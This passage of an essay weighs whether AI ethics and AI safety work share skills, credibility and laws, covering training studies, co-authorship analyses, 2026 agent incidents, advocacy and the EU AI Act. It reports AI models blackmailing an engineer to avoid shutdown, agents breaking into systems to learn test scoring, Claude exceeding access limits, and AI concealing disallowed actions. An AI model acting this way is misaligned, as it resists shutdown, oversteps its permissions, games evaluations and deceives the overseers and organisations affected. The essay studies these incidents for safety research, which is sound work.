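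In the discussion that followed, Christiano was working on anomaly detection, which looks for cases where a model produces a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason. Casper expected this to be useful for driverless cars, but Christiano doubted it because the research was meant for two other problems. An advanced AI might give the answer a person would give instead of the answer it has reason to think is true, or it might behave well only while it believes someone is testing it. Neither is a serious problem for cars. Engineers can check what was on the road, and crashes usually happen because the software can't drive safely in that situation, rather than because it can but chooses not to.

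Casper answered that any misaligned model will do something bad in some circumstances, and that tools for finding well-hidden faults ought to find ordinary ones too. One example was a method that detects truthfulness by comparing a model's internal activity on contrasting statements. Researchers could use it to look for other properties by changing the statements.

Whether the skills carry over depends mainly on whether the work improves a method in general or fits it to a single use. A more reliable way of reading a model's internal activity would help with both making self-driving cars safer and detecting deception, but knowing which road markings a particular car misreads wouldn't help with deception. Much present-day work fits a method to a single use, because the client wants a hiring system or a car that works and has no reason to pay for more.

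Christiano also objected to blurring the two. If reviewers judged the anomaly research by how well it prevented car crashes, they would find many of its technical choices strange, and satisfying them would push the research in the wrong direction. A safety group that depends on money for present-day applications could have the same problem.

### Does good behaviour carry over when models are trained?

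Researchers can train a model on one kind of situation and measure its behaviour in another. These experiments show whether good behaviour carries over within a model, not whether people's skills carry over. But if training a model to handle everyday situations also makes it safer in dangerous ones, people who know how to do that training have a skill that is useful for both.

The best evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In earlier tests, Anthropic had put models in fictional dilemmas, and Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this largely to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary conversations, which was enough for a chatbot but did not reliably make a model behave well as an agent that reads email and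 uses software.

They then tried different kinds of additional training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
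| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row is surprising because the advice came from ordinary chats about problems such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, yet it worked as well as 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test. It also led to better behaviour on a broader audit, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the test had mostly taught the model to do well on that test.

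This is good evidence for Casper's side, since training on everyday ethical problems improved behaviour in a situation much closer to loss of control. But the improvement also depended on the last step of preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers left out that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time. A company that trains a chatbot to give inoffensive advice shouldn't expect the same benefit.

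In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large enough set reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. The same alignment training can therefore carry over well in one model and badly in another.

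Lindsey was less encouraging in December 2026, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues reported several methods that carried over and one obvious method that didn't, and they don't fully understand why. They worked mostly with small and medium-sized models and used fictional scenarios. They also warn that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

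Anthropic's alignment researchers did this work to fix an alignment problem, which matters for the capacity claim. They used everyday dilemmas but did not need a team with experience in reducing bias or protecting children. Such a team might help identify side effects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for making language models less toxic also biased them against marginalised groups, which a safety researcher who has never measured bias could easily miss.

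Experience in running this sort of training may also become less scarce. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes having Claude train other models by itself to do better on public benchmarks of common alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). If AI can do the routine part, there is little need for people who learned it by fixing today's chatbots. Deciding what counts as good behaviour, and noticing when a benchmark fails to measure it, would still take judgement.

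### How often do researchers cross over?

If the skills overlap this much, one might expect many researchers to work on both kinds of problem. Two large studies of published papers have examined how separate the fields are.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on ethics or safety from 102,329 papers at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labeled a paper pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both. They classified authors the same way, based on their papers. They then drew a network linking coauthors, leaving out anyone with a single paper.

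In this network, 83.1% of the links joined people on the same side. The figure would have been about half if researchers had picked co-authors without regard to field. Roytburg and Miller describe these same-side links as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

That reading is too strong. The method assigns authors to a side based on their papers, so sharing a paper makes two authors more likely to be assigned to the same side, and some of the agreement is built in. Two people who work exclusively on opposite sides also can't have written a paper together, because it would have to be purely about both subjects. The links across the divide must therefore involve mixed authors whom the calculation assigned to one side. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% were mixed.

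Roytburg and Miller also describe the connection between the fields as fragile, but it depends on a few prolific people barely more than chance would predict. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but the results they report are for authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most research networks depend on a few prolific people in this way.

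The share of pairs connected at all is a better sign of separation. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, modestly below the 21.5% connected when the labels were random.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the contents of 1,775 ethics papers from that field's two main conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it dealt with the other field's positions and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They classed a paper as disengaged if it scored low on both, and 95.4% of the papers did.

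Of the other 163 papers, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 seriously tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field (1.48% against 0.34%).

Most of the papers classed as "disengaged" had no occasion to discuss the other field. A paper about a faster way to find faults in a network, for example, has no particular reason to mention discrimination law. The classification is also uncertain for borderline papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked all the papers that the model first placed in the three small groups, but only 100 of the roughly 3,400 it classed as disengaged. Their agreement with the model was moderate at first and improved after they read its reasons and revised some of their own scores, so the final agreement isn't an independent check.

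AI ethics and AI safety papers covered some of the same problems, even when they didn't discuss the other field. Both fields study transparency, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use, and systems that fail when their data change, but often for different purposes. When the data change, for instance, ethics researchers ask whether a system is still fair, while safety researchers ask whether it still works.

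The 59 papers that tried to connect the fields are a little discouraging if you hope technical skills will cross over. They were mostly about values and governance. None dealt with making models robust against attack, while about a fifth of the papers that didn't engage with the other field did. Papers that engaged with the other field also raised discrimination as a danger more often but contributed methods for measuring or reducing it less often, though these two differences could be due to chance.

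Neither study measures skill. A bias auditor who takes a job testing models for dangerous capabilities may never write a joint paper, and two co-authors may divide the work so that neither learns from the other. These papers also don't cover most of what auditors and investigators do for companies and governments.

One could still use Roytburg and Miller's data to answer a more useful question, which is who moved between ethics and safety, and in which direction. More than 2,300 of the repeat authors have published on both. It would at least fit the capacity claim if many of them began with fairness and later wrote about dangerous capabilities, but not if most went from safety to ethics or published on both from the start. One could then ask those who moved which methods they had kept.

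### Investigating incidents

Present harm and future danger overlap most in incidents with AI agents, and investigators had a lot of these to study in 2026.

In investigating the Hugging Face break-in, METR had to establish what many agents had done together. It found that about 1,200 had exchanged messages, many more than took part in the attack. METR also looked into their motives and concluded that they seemed to want to find out how the test was scored more than to steal the answers. The motive matters because if agents break rules out of preoccupation with their score, securing the answers better won't be enough, and developers will need to change how they train and test the agents.

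OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) but missed others. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across another set in August while compiling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January.

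Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. In all four, a setup mistake had connected Claude to the open internet even though it had been told it was in a simulation.

Investigators learned from the earlier failure that they had to know which records existed before they could search them properly. The larger search also differed greatly from a hiring audit, where a few thousand decisions may be enough. Here a handful of serious cases lay among hundreds of millions of records, far too many for people to read. Using Claude to review Claude solves the problem of volume, but a model may miss the same mistakes in a transcript that it made when it acted. Finding the four known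 cases again is some reassurance, though only about incidents of that type.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that was restricted or cost money, and exceeded limits on its web access. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

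These failures happened during ordinary tasks such as searching the web and filling in forms, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026). In most of them, Claude couldn't finish a task as instructed and worked around a restriction when it should have stopped, a pattern Anthropic calls persistence. Anthropic thinks that spelling out the targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. But people give agents vague instructions every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and on separate programs that monitor for bad behaviour. It turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations while it checked its security and monitoring.

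Someone who has investigated a welfare agency's faulty software would recognise much of this. Both kinds of investigator must secure the records, work out a timeline, separate the system's fault from its operator's, and tell the people affected. The welfare investigator, though, usually works from outside, using claimants' testimony and documents the agency would rather not release. The investigators of 2026 had internal company transcripts, which outsiders need permission to see. Outside methods could become more useful now that the Hugging Face break-in has led to a lawsuit.

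AI investigators also have to consider that the system they are investigating may hide what it did. Lindsey mentions attempts by AI systems to cover up disallowed actions, and notes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Finding that out takes interpretability work, so an investigator with a background in welfare software would need a colleague who can look inside the model.

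Work on incidents like these is present-day harm work, and its methods need little adapting for catastrophic risk because the systems and the misbehaviour are of the same kind. It is the clearest case of a skill that serves both purposes. But the investigators came mainly from AI companies and from METR, which already worked on dangerous capabilities. Their experience is a reason to study agent incidents, but it is weak evidence about the value of work on deepfakes or lending.

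Investigation also depends on failures small enough for people to learn from. Anthropic could still notify the victim and change its tests when it found, in August, a break-in from January. If a more capable system's first serious failure were a catastrophe, there might be no chance to make corrections afterwards. A system that was good at concealment might also leave few minor incidents to investigate.

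## Does a record on present-day harms earn trust on catastrophic risk?

Investigators can do excellent work on an AI incident and still change nothing if nobody in power believes them. Advocates of the capacity claim often argue that work on deepfakes or biased lending earns a group the credibility it will need later. "Credibility" can mean that officials think the group is competent, that they think it is honest about its motives, or that they give it access. A group can have one of these without the others, as tobacco lobbyists did when they kept excellent access to legislators long after the public had stopped thinking they were honest.

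Suppose a small charity spends three years on sexual deepfakes. Its figures prove accurate, a parliamentary committee quotes them, and its director gets to know the committee's staff. The charity then sends them a paper arguing that AI may kill everyone. The staff may consider it because of the charity's record, or decide that the charity has strayed outside its subject. They may also start to wonder whether it ever cared about deepfakes, in which case the earlier work lowers trust because it looks like a way to gain access. Work on bias has come to look partisan in the United States, so it may make some policymakers less willing to meet a group, even if it makes others more willing.

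### What audiences hold against an expert

Suspicion about motives can damage a claim's credibility as much as a real flaw in the evidence. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 American college students a series of short scientific claims attributed to named scientists. One claim, from a Dr. Martinez, was that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Half of the main claims came with a sentence that undermined either the research or the scientist. Students rated how far they favoured each claim on a six-point scale. The table shows how much lower the ratings were when claims came with such a sentence than when the same claims appeared alone. The effect size is the change divided by its standard deviation.

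| What students learned | Change in rating | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| The scientist made up data in an earlier paper | −0.79 | 0.58 |
| The scientist made up data in this study | −0.70 | 0.51 |
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | −0.63 | 0.44 |
| The scientist had a financial interest in the result | −0.59 | 0.41 |
| Other researchers thought the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | 0.11 |
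| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | −0.07 | 0.05 |

The first four changes did not differ reliably from one another, and the last two did not differ reliably from zero. After a second experiment with 199 adults, Barnes and colleagues concluded that an alleged conflict of interest may be as influential as alleged fraud.

This suggests that suspicion of a hidden motive could reduce trust in the charity by more than a reputation for competence had raised it. The comparison is loose, because the students had no history with these scientists, so the experiment can't show how far three years of reliable figures would protect someone from that loss of trust. The conflict of interest was also about money, and fear of extinction is a different kind of motive. The results don't show that competence hardly matters either, since a scientist with a poor degree still had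 a doctorate and a university job.

Research on activist scientists comes closer to a campaigner's position. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026), 491 Americans read profiles of two environmental scientists. One gave public lectures and spoke to the media, while the other went to rallies and wrote to politicians. Participants thought the activist was slightly less competent, by about 0.15 standard deviations, and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. A second, preregistered study of 636 participants compared a scientist who took part in civil disobedience with one who only taught and did research. Participants again thought the activist was less competent and more hypocritical, and they also trusted the activist's whole field less. If the same is true in AI, a campaign could reduce trust in researchers who never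 joined it.

In the first study, however, the activist also wrote of doing research "closely aligned to my personal passions and my politics". Participants may have reacted more to that admission than to the rallies. Two experiments in *Values in environmental research* suggest that scientists can lose credibility by publicly acknowledging their values, depending on whether the reader shares those values and whether the conclusions fit them. Credibility also depends on whether the scientist is describing evidence or recommending a policy.

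Other findings are less worrying for advocates. *Advocacy* is an interview study of 47 climate scientists that also reviews earlier experiments. According to the study, scientists can argue for widely accepted measures, such as cutting carbon dioxide emissions, without losing public credibility, but they do lose credibility when they advocate certain more specific measures. A safety group might therefore keep its credibility while campaigning for child safety laws and lose credibility only when it asks for something controversial, such as a halt to AI development.

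An average can also hide a split in opinion. Thürmer and colleagues cite surveys taken just before and after the 2017 March for Science in the United States, in which liberals' opinions of scientists improved and conservatives' worsened. An AI group could finish a campaign with the same average reputation but half as many people willing to meet with it.

### Does being right about one thing help with another?

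None of these experiments followed an advocate from one subject to another, which a test of the capacity claim would require. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* gives a partial answer. People in the United States and Japan had to decide whether to accept an expert's answer that seemed wrong. They accepted it more often if they had seen for themselves that the expert was reliable than if they had only read an argument saying so. The difference was larger in Japan.

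A warning about superintelligence also seems wrong to many people when they first hear it, so a group's record may help most with officials who watched the group build that record. They can't easily pass their trust on to a colleague by describing it, and much of it may be lost when they leave. But the expert in the experiment had proved reliable at the same sort of task, whereas a group with good figures on deepfakes is asking officials to extend their trust much further, to warnings about superintelligence.

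People carry trust from one subject to another, though sometimes for bad reasons. In an American experiment on sorting geometric shapes, participants preferred advice from people who shared their politics, even after seeing that others were better at the task. An AI group's political allies may likewise listen to it about catastrophe because they like its politics, while its opponents may not, however good its research was.

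A wary official also has some reason to discount a good record on lesser matters, because dishonest people can build one too. Ettinger and Jehiel (2020), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, recall how the Germans took over a Soviet spy network in the Second World War and at first kept sending Moscow accurate and important reports, presumably to keep its trust so that they could deceive it later.

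### The case for saying it outright

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that people who fear extinction from AI damage their credibility by leading with lesser dangers. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so a speaker who seems ashamed of that fear invites them to dismiss it. He calls a milder message "useless at best" because it directs attention to the wrong problem. At worst, he says, it makes people suspicious, because they wonder why campaigners who really believed that everyone was going to die would ask for annual reports.

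The annual reports refer to SB 1047, a California bill on powerful AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. One drafter took the veto as proof that this was bad advice and that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares disagreed, arguing that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance had never understood the bill to be about extinction, because they said that regulation would benefit China or established technology companies. California enacted the more modest SB 53 a few months after the essay appeared, which somewhat supports the drafter's view.

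Soares has some evidence that bluntness works. At a dinner with an elected official, the boldest thing the other guests would say was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and thought this could begin within three years. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky also asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and five gave strong praise. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. The drafter of SB 1047 found the endorsements surprising, but pointed out that success in 2025 doesn't show the same approach would have worked in 2023.

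Soares also advises people to cite the Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies who share their concern. That may work at a dinner in Washington, but warnings from AI executives did not move conservatives in the 2026 dial tests.

The bigger difficulty is that this evidence is about people who hide or soften what they believe. Nuclear material in Iranian hands would itself be a catastrophic danger, as would the harms that SB 1047 addressed. Neither example involves a group that worked on deepfakes because it thought deepfakes were bad, and such a group gives nobody a reason for suspicion. The argument applies to people who work on deepfakes mainly to be heard on extinction and don't admit it, and the experiment on conflicts of interest suggests they do have reason to worry.

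A commenter on LessWrong objects to talking about present harms for another reason. The commenter thinks the main problem is getting people to understand that AI companies are trying to build something more capable than any human, that nobody knows how to control its motives reliably, and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to stop alone. The commenter says that listeners, and even people at the companies, keep imagining a better chatbot instead, and that talking about present harms without connecting them to this problem distracts more than it helps.

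The commenter thinks the policies that would help are drastic, such as forbidding private individuals to own more than eight GPUs (the chips that run AI) or negotiating a pause with China. On this view, politicians won't adopt them without a fairly accurate idea of what is at stake. The commenter would feel differently if there were good policies that only lacked votes.

So the objection depends on which policies one thinks are needed. A legislator can vote for compulsory incident reporting without believing in superintelligence, and may do so because a group's figures have always been reliable. A pause, however, would require governments to make a large sacrifice to avoid something nobody has seen, and reliable figures on deepfakes don't help them judge whether it will happen.

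### Joining others without hiding the reason

A group can reduce suspicion by stating its own priority and working with others on shared goals. PauseAI UK takes roughly this approach. It campaigns openly for a global pause in AI development and tells supporters that it focuses on human-level and superhuman AI rather than current harms. But it also supports making developers liable for harm, and it has marched with a group that campaigns on present harms. It describes job losses and autonomous weapons as important in themselves and as a "stepping stone" towards confronting extinction.

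This is honest, since a partner who reads it knows why PauseAI UK is there. The experiments on scientists who admit their values suggest that such openness loses some trust, but being found out would probably lose more. Anyone can look up an AI group's donors, its staff's former employers and their old forum posts, so the group is unlikely to hide a priority for long. Openness doesn't answer the LessWrong objection, though, because an honest speaker can still leave listeners thinking about chatbots. Anton Leicht also warns that support organised by safety groups can look manufactured, and openness may not fix that.

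### A letter about broken promises

PauseAI UK believes that an open letter about Google DeepMind "helped to establish our voice in British AI policy". At an international summit in 2024, Google and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' risks and to disclose whether outside bodies helped test them. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report and published a six-page one three weeks later. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* adds that the report's first version didn't mention outside testing and that later versions mentioned outside testers without naming them.

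Members of PauseAI UK emailed their MPs, and 60 British parliamentarians signed the letter, published that August. It asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and to name the testers. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute had checked the model. Google had given the institute access only after releasing the model.

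Several of the MPs who signed later spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had helped to organise. Google gave the institute its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before releasing it. Both facts fit the group's account, but PauseAI UK reported them while seeking funding, and Google may have changed its practice for other reasons. One reader of the funding appeal asked how many MPs had used the group's notes for their speeches, and how many close relationships it had formed.

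The letter concerned promises about the most advanced models and named no victim, so it is not an example of credibility earned through work on present-day harm. It was probably persuasive because MPs could check the dates themselves and sign without endorsing a pause. A group that worries about catastrophe can find small, checkable issues like this within its own subject.

Present-day work may have helped the letter a little, because one signatory, Baroness Kidron, campaigns on digital rights and children's safety online. Another signatory, Lord Browne, is a former defence secretary, and his name would have given the letter weight in any case.

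### METR's access to Anthropic

METR gained closer access by working directly on dangerous capabilities. In 2023 its founder, Beth Barnes, described tests of whether GPT-4 and Claude could gain resources on their own and evade human oversight. The team thought that AI systems could eventually pose very large risks, but that those models were not yet capable enough to do so. METR has since worked with five large AI companies on trial risk assessments.

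METR's terms for reviewing Anthropic have improved. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had only the company's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced employee-like access for a METR team in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company has given six METR employees equipment and workspace, and that they can use much the same tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into them.

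*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions and describe the gaps, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, and not everyone does. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a scathing post written a month before the access began, SE Gyges (2026) objects that METR's staff have friends at AI companies, that METR has only about 35 employees, and that Anthropic could throw them out. METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts a significant amount of free use of their models.

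METR has access and a reputation for competence, but some people doubt its independence. Groups that work on present-day harms could have a stronger reputation for independence. Some AI ethics researchers damaged their careers by criticising their employers, and few people would accuse them of being too friendly with AI companies. If these researchers vouched for a finding about catastrophic risk, they might convince people who don't trust METR, provided the companies let them see the evidence.

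METR's success shows that a group doesn't need a record on bias or deepfakes to get inside access to an AI company. It is weaker evidence about legislators, because Anthropic's leaders already worried about catastrophe and METR didn't have to persuade them that the subject was serious. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, published two months before the access began, may have helped its reputation, but it had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before then.

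Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluating its models. Hugging Face has employed well-known AI ethics researchers, including Margaret Mitchell. If their work leads to a role in assessing catastrophic risk, that would be a much better example of transfer than PauseAI UK or METR. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic may be interested in the company's experience of that attack rather than its ethics work.

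## Have laws and agencies made for present-day harms been used against larger risks?

Laws and agencies usually last longer than a group's reputation, which can disappear when the officials who knew the group change jobs. They also carry powers that a reputation doesn't, such as demanding a company's records or fining it. If a government creates them because of discrimination or harm to children and later uses them against catastrophic risk, they may be the most useful result of work on present-day harms. The European Union's AI Act is the best example of this so far. In the United States and Britain, most of what governments have done about catastrophic risk began separately from work on present-day harms.

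### A dispute among Europe's ethics experts

In June 2018 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence to write ethics guidelines. One of its 52 members was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Two of the centre's researchers, Avin and Belfield, commented on the group's draft in *Response to the European Commission’s High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*. People worried about catastrophe therefore took part in a process that was mainly about rights and fairness.

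The December 2018 draft listed five areas of concern: identifying people without their consent, AI that passes for human, state scoring of citizens, autonomous weapons, and "potential longer-term concerns", which included conscious AI and AGI that improves itself without supervision. The experts wrote that these longer-term developments might be very unlikely but could do very great harm, and so deserved some research. In a footnote, they warned that a self-improving system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had carefully built those values in. The group acknowledged that its members had not agreed on the passage about longer-term concerns and called it "highly controversial".

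The final guidelines of April 2019 left the passage out. *No red lines* (Klöver and Fanta) describes how this happened, relying largely on Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group. The group had asked Metzinger and a colleague from the retailer Zalando to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Industry representatives, who made up half the group, successfully pressed to have the term removed from the whole document. Metzinger (2019) told the European Parliament that no non-negotiable red lines remained.

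The passage on long-term risk had different opponents. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if it stayed in. Only a footnote survived, which recorded that some members thought superintelligence could be a long-term risk and many others thought this unrealistic. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, recalls that none of the text he worked on with Metzinger made it into the final version. Metzinger nevertheless considered the guidelines the best in the world on their subject.

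This account comes mostly from one member. Dignum and Floridi may have feared that a page about conscious machines would make the rest of the document look foolish. Still, a seat in an ethics process didn't get catastrophic risk into the document, and AI ethics specialists were among those who kept it out.

### From uses of AI to powerful models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal drew on product safety law and sorted uses of AI by how much harm they could do. It would ban a few uses and require risk management, good records and human oversight for high-risk ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. For some others, such as chatbots, companies would only have to tell people they were dealing with a machine.

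Much of what industry had deleted in 2019 came back in the proposal, which banned social scoring by public authorities, restricted live face recognition by the police, and required disclosure of AI that could pass for human. Those were three of the four areas Metzinger's workshops had marked out. The law doesn't cover the fourth, autonomous weapons, because it excludes military AI. The preamble to the final Act also repeats the principles of the 2019 guidelines. So the expert group's work on present-day concerns fed into a binding law, even where the group itself had backed down.

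Nothing similar happened to the passage on long-term risk. The 2021 proposal had no rules for models whose general capabilities make them dangerous. The same model can write a birthday poem and help with a cyberattack. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, point out that a general-purpose model is hard to place in any of the risk categories because it has no specific purpose.

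In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, Slovenia drafted an article on general-purpose AI for the EU's AI Act. Slovenia then chaired the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. The article would have spared developers of such systems most duties unless they intended a high-risk use. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, called this a "double-edged sword". The article would have let companies avoid checks on the systems that most needed them, but it also created a place in the law for rules that would apply only to those systems.

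The Future of Life Institute tried to use that opening in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). It proposed that developers foresee misuse of their systems, look regularly for new risks, and have an outside body check the systems before sale. Its examples were ordinary harms: one model had shown bias against Muslims, some had revealed personal data, and a chatbot had told someone to commit suicide. Other researchers had documented these failures, and the institute, which was worried about catastrophe, used their findings to argue for regulating the models themselves. This is a small example of people using work on present-day harms for a larger purpose, although the EU did not adopt the institute's text as written.

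The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a new section in the Council's text that applied requirements for high-risk AI to general-purpose systems. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), the Council left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later. After ChatGPT, deferring them was no longer enough, and in June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for developers of foundation models, the large models that companies use to build other products. The rules for general-purpose AI became one of the most disputed parts of the law. Negotiators settled them only in December 2023, in talks that lasted 36 hours, according to Gstrein and colleagues.

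The compromise gave general-purpose models their own chapter, which *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) calls a "parallel governance track". The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, or ten million billion billion. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) notes that this threshold is purely mathematical, whereas the Act's older categories depend on what people use a system for. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) lists what the developer of such a model must do:

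- tell the Commission within two weeks that the model has met the criteria
- evaluate it by up-to-date methods
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- protect the model and its hardware against attack
- report serious incidents.

The EU law's preamble gives examples of systemic risk that include help with chemical and biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and loss of human control, as well as discrimination and disinformation. Five years earlier, the expert group had reduced dangers like the first three to a footnote.

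### Would Europe have had these rules anyway?

The AI Act passes the first two of the three tests for transfer fairly easily. The proposal existed before legislators added rules on systemic risk, and they clearly used it, because the new chapter is part of the same regulation. They took over a bill already under negotiation, with its legal basis, committees and system of penalties. They reused much less of its content, because sorting AI by use didn't work for models without a fixed use.

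It is less certain that the EU would have lacked these rules if the AI Act had not already been under way, since EU politicians wanted to act after ChatGPT and might have started a separate law. But the AI Act took 39 months from proposal to publication. At that pace, a law proposed in June 2023 would have been published in September 2026, and the Commission could have enforced it only from late 2028. By 2025 EU policymakers had also shifted towards simpler rules and competitiveness, so a new law might have been weaker or failed to pass.

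The EU can legislate faster, as it did in 2026 when it amended the AI Act about six months after the Commission proposed the changes. A short emergency law on powerful models was therefore possible, though delaying the deadlines in an existing law is easier than agreeing on new duties. I estimate that the older bill saved the EU at least a year or two, which is a large gain for anyone who expects dangerous systems soon.

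The bill came mainly from Commission officials, who wanted common rules for the EU's market as well as protection for citizens. Work by ethics researchers and digital rights groups shaped it, but they deserve only part of the credit. The groups that pushed to extend the bill also mattered, because without them it might have done nothing about catastrophic risk. NEWS.am, repeating a Politico report, describes the Future of Life Institute as effective in Brussels, where it won arguments against Google and Microsoft.

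### Where the AI Act stands

The later addition to the law already applies, but much of the original does not yet. The dates below come from the European Parliament's October 2026 briefing, *AI Act*, except for the original deadlines, which come from the 2024 text.

| Part of the law | Applies from | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 | unchanged |
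| General-purpose models, including systemic risk | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2027 | August 2026 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2028 | August 2027 |

The rules for high-risk systems were delayed mainly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed their deadline in April 2025 and again in August 2025, and published the first standard in October 2026. The rules for general-purpose models could go ahead because companies have an interim code of practice to follow. Raposo, who thinks the law demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the 2026 amendments only provided more time.

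The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed documents about that summer's break-ins by their agents, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). In November the office asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

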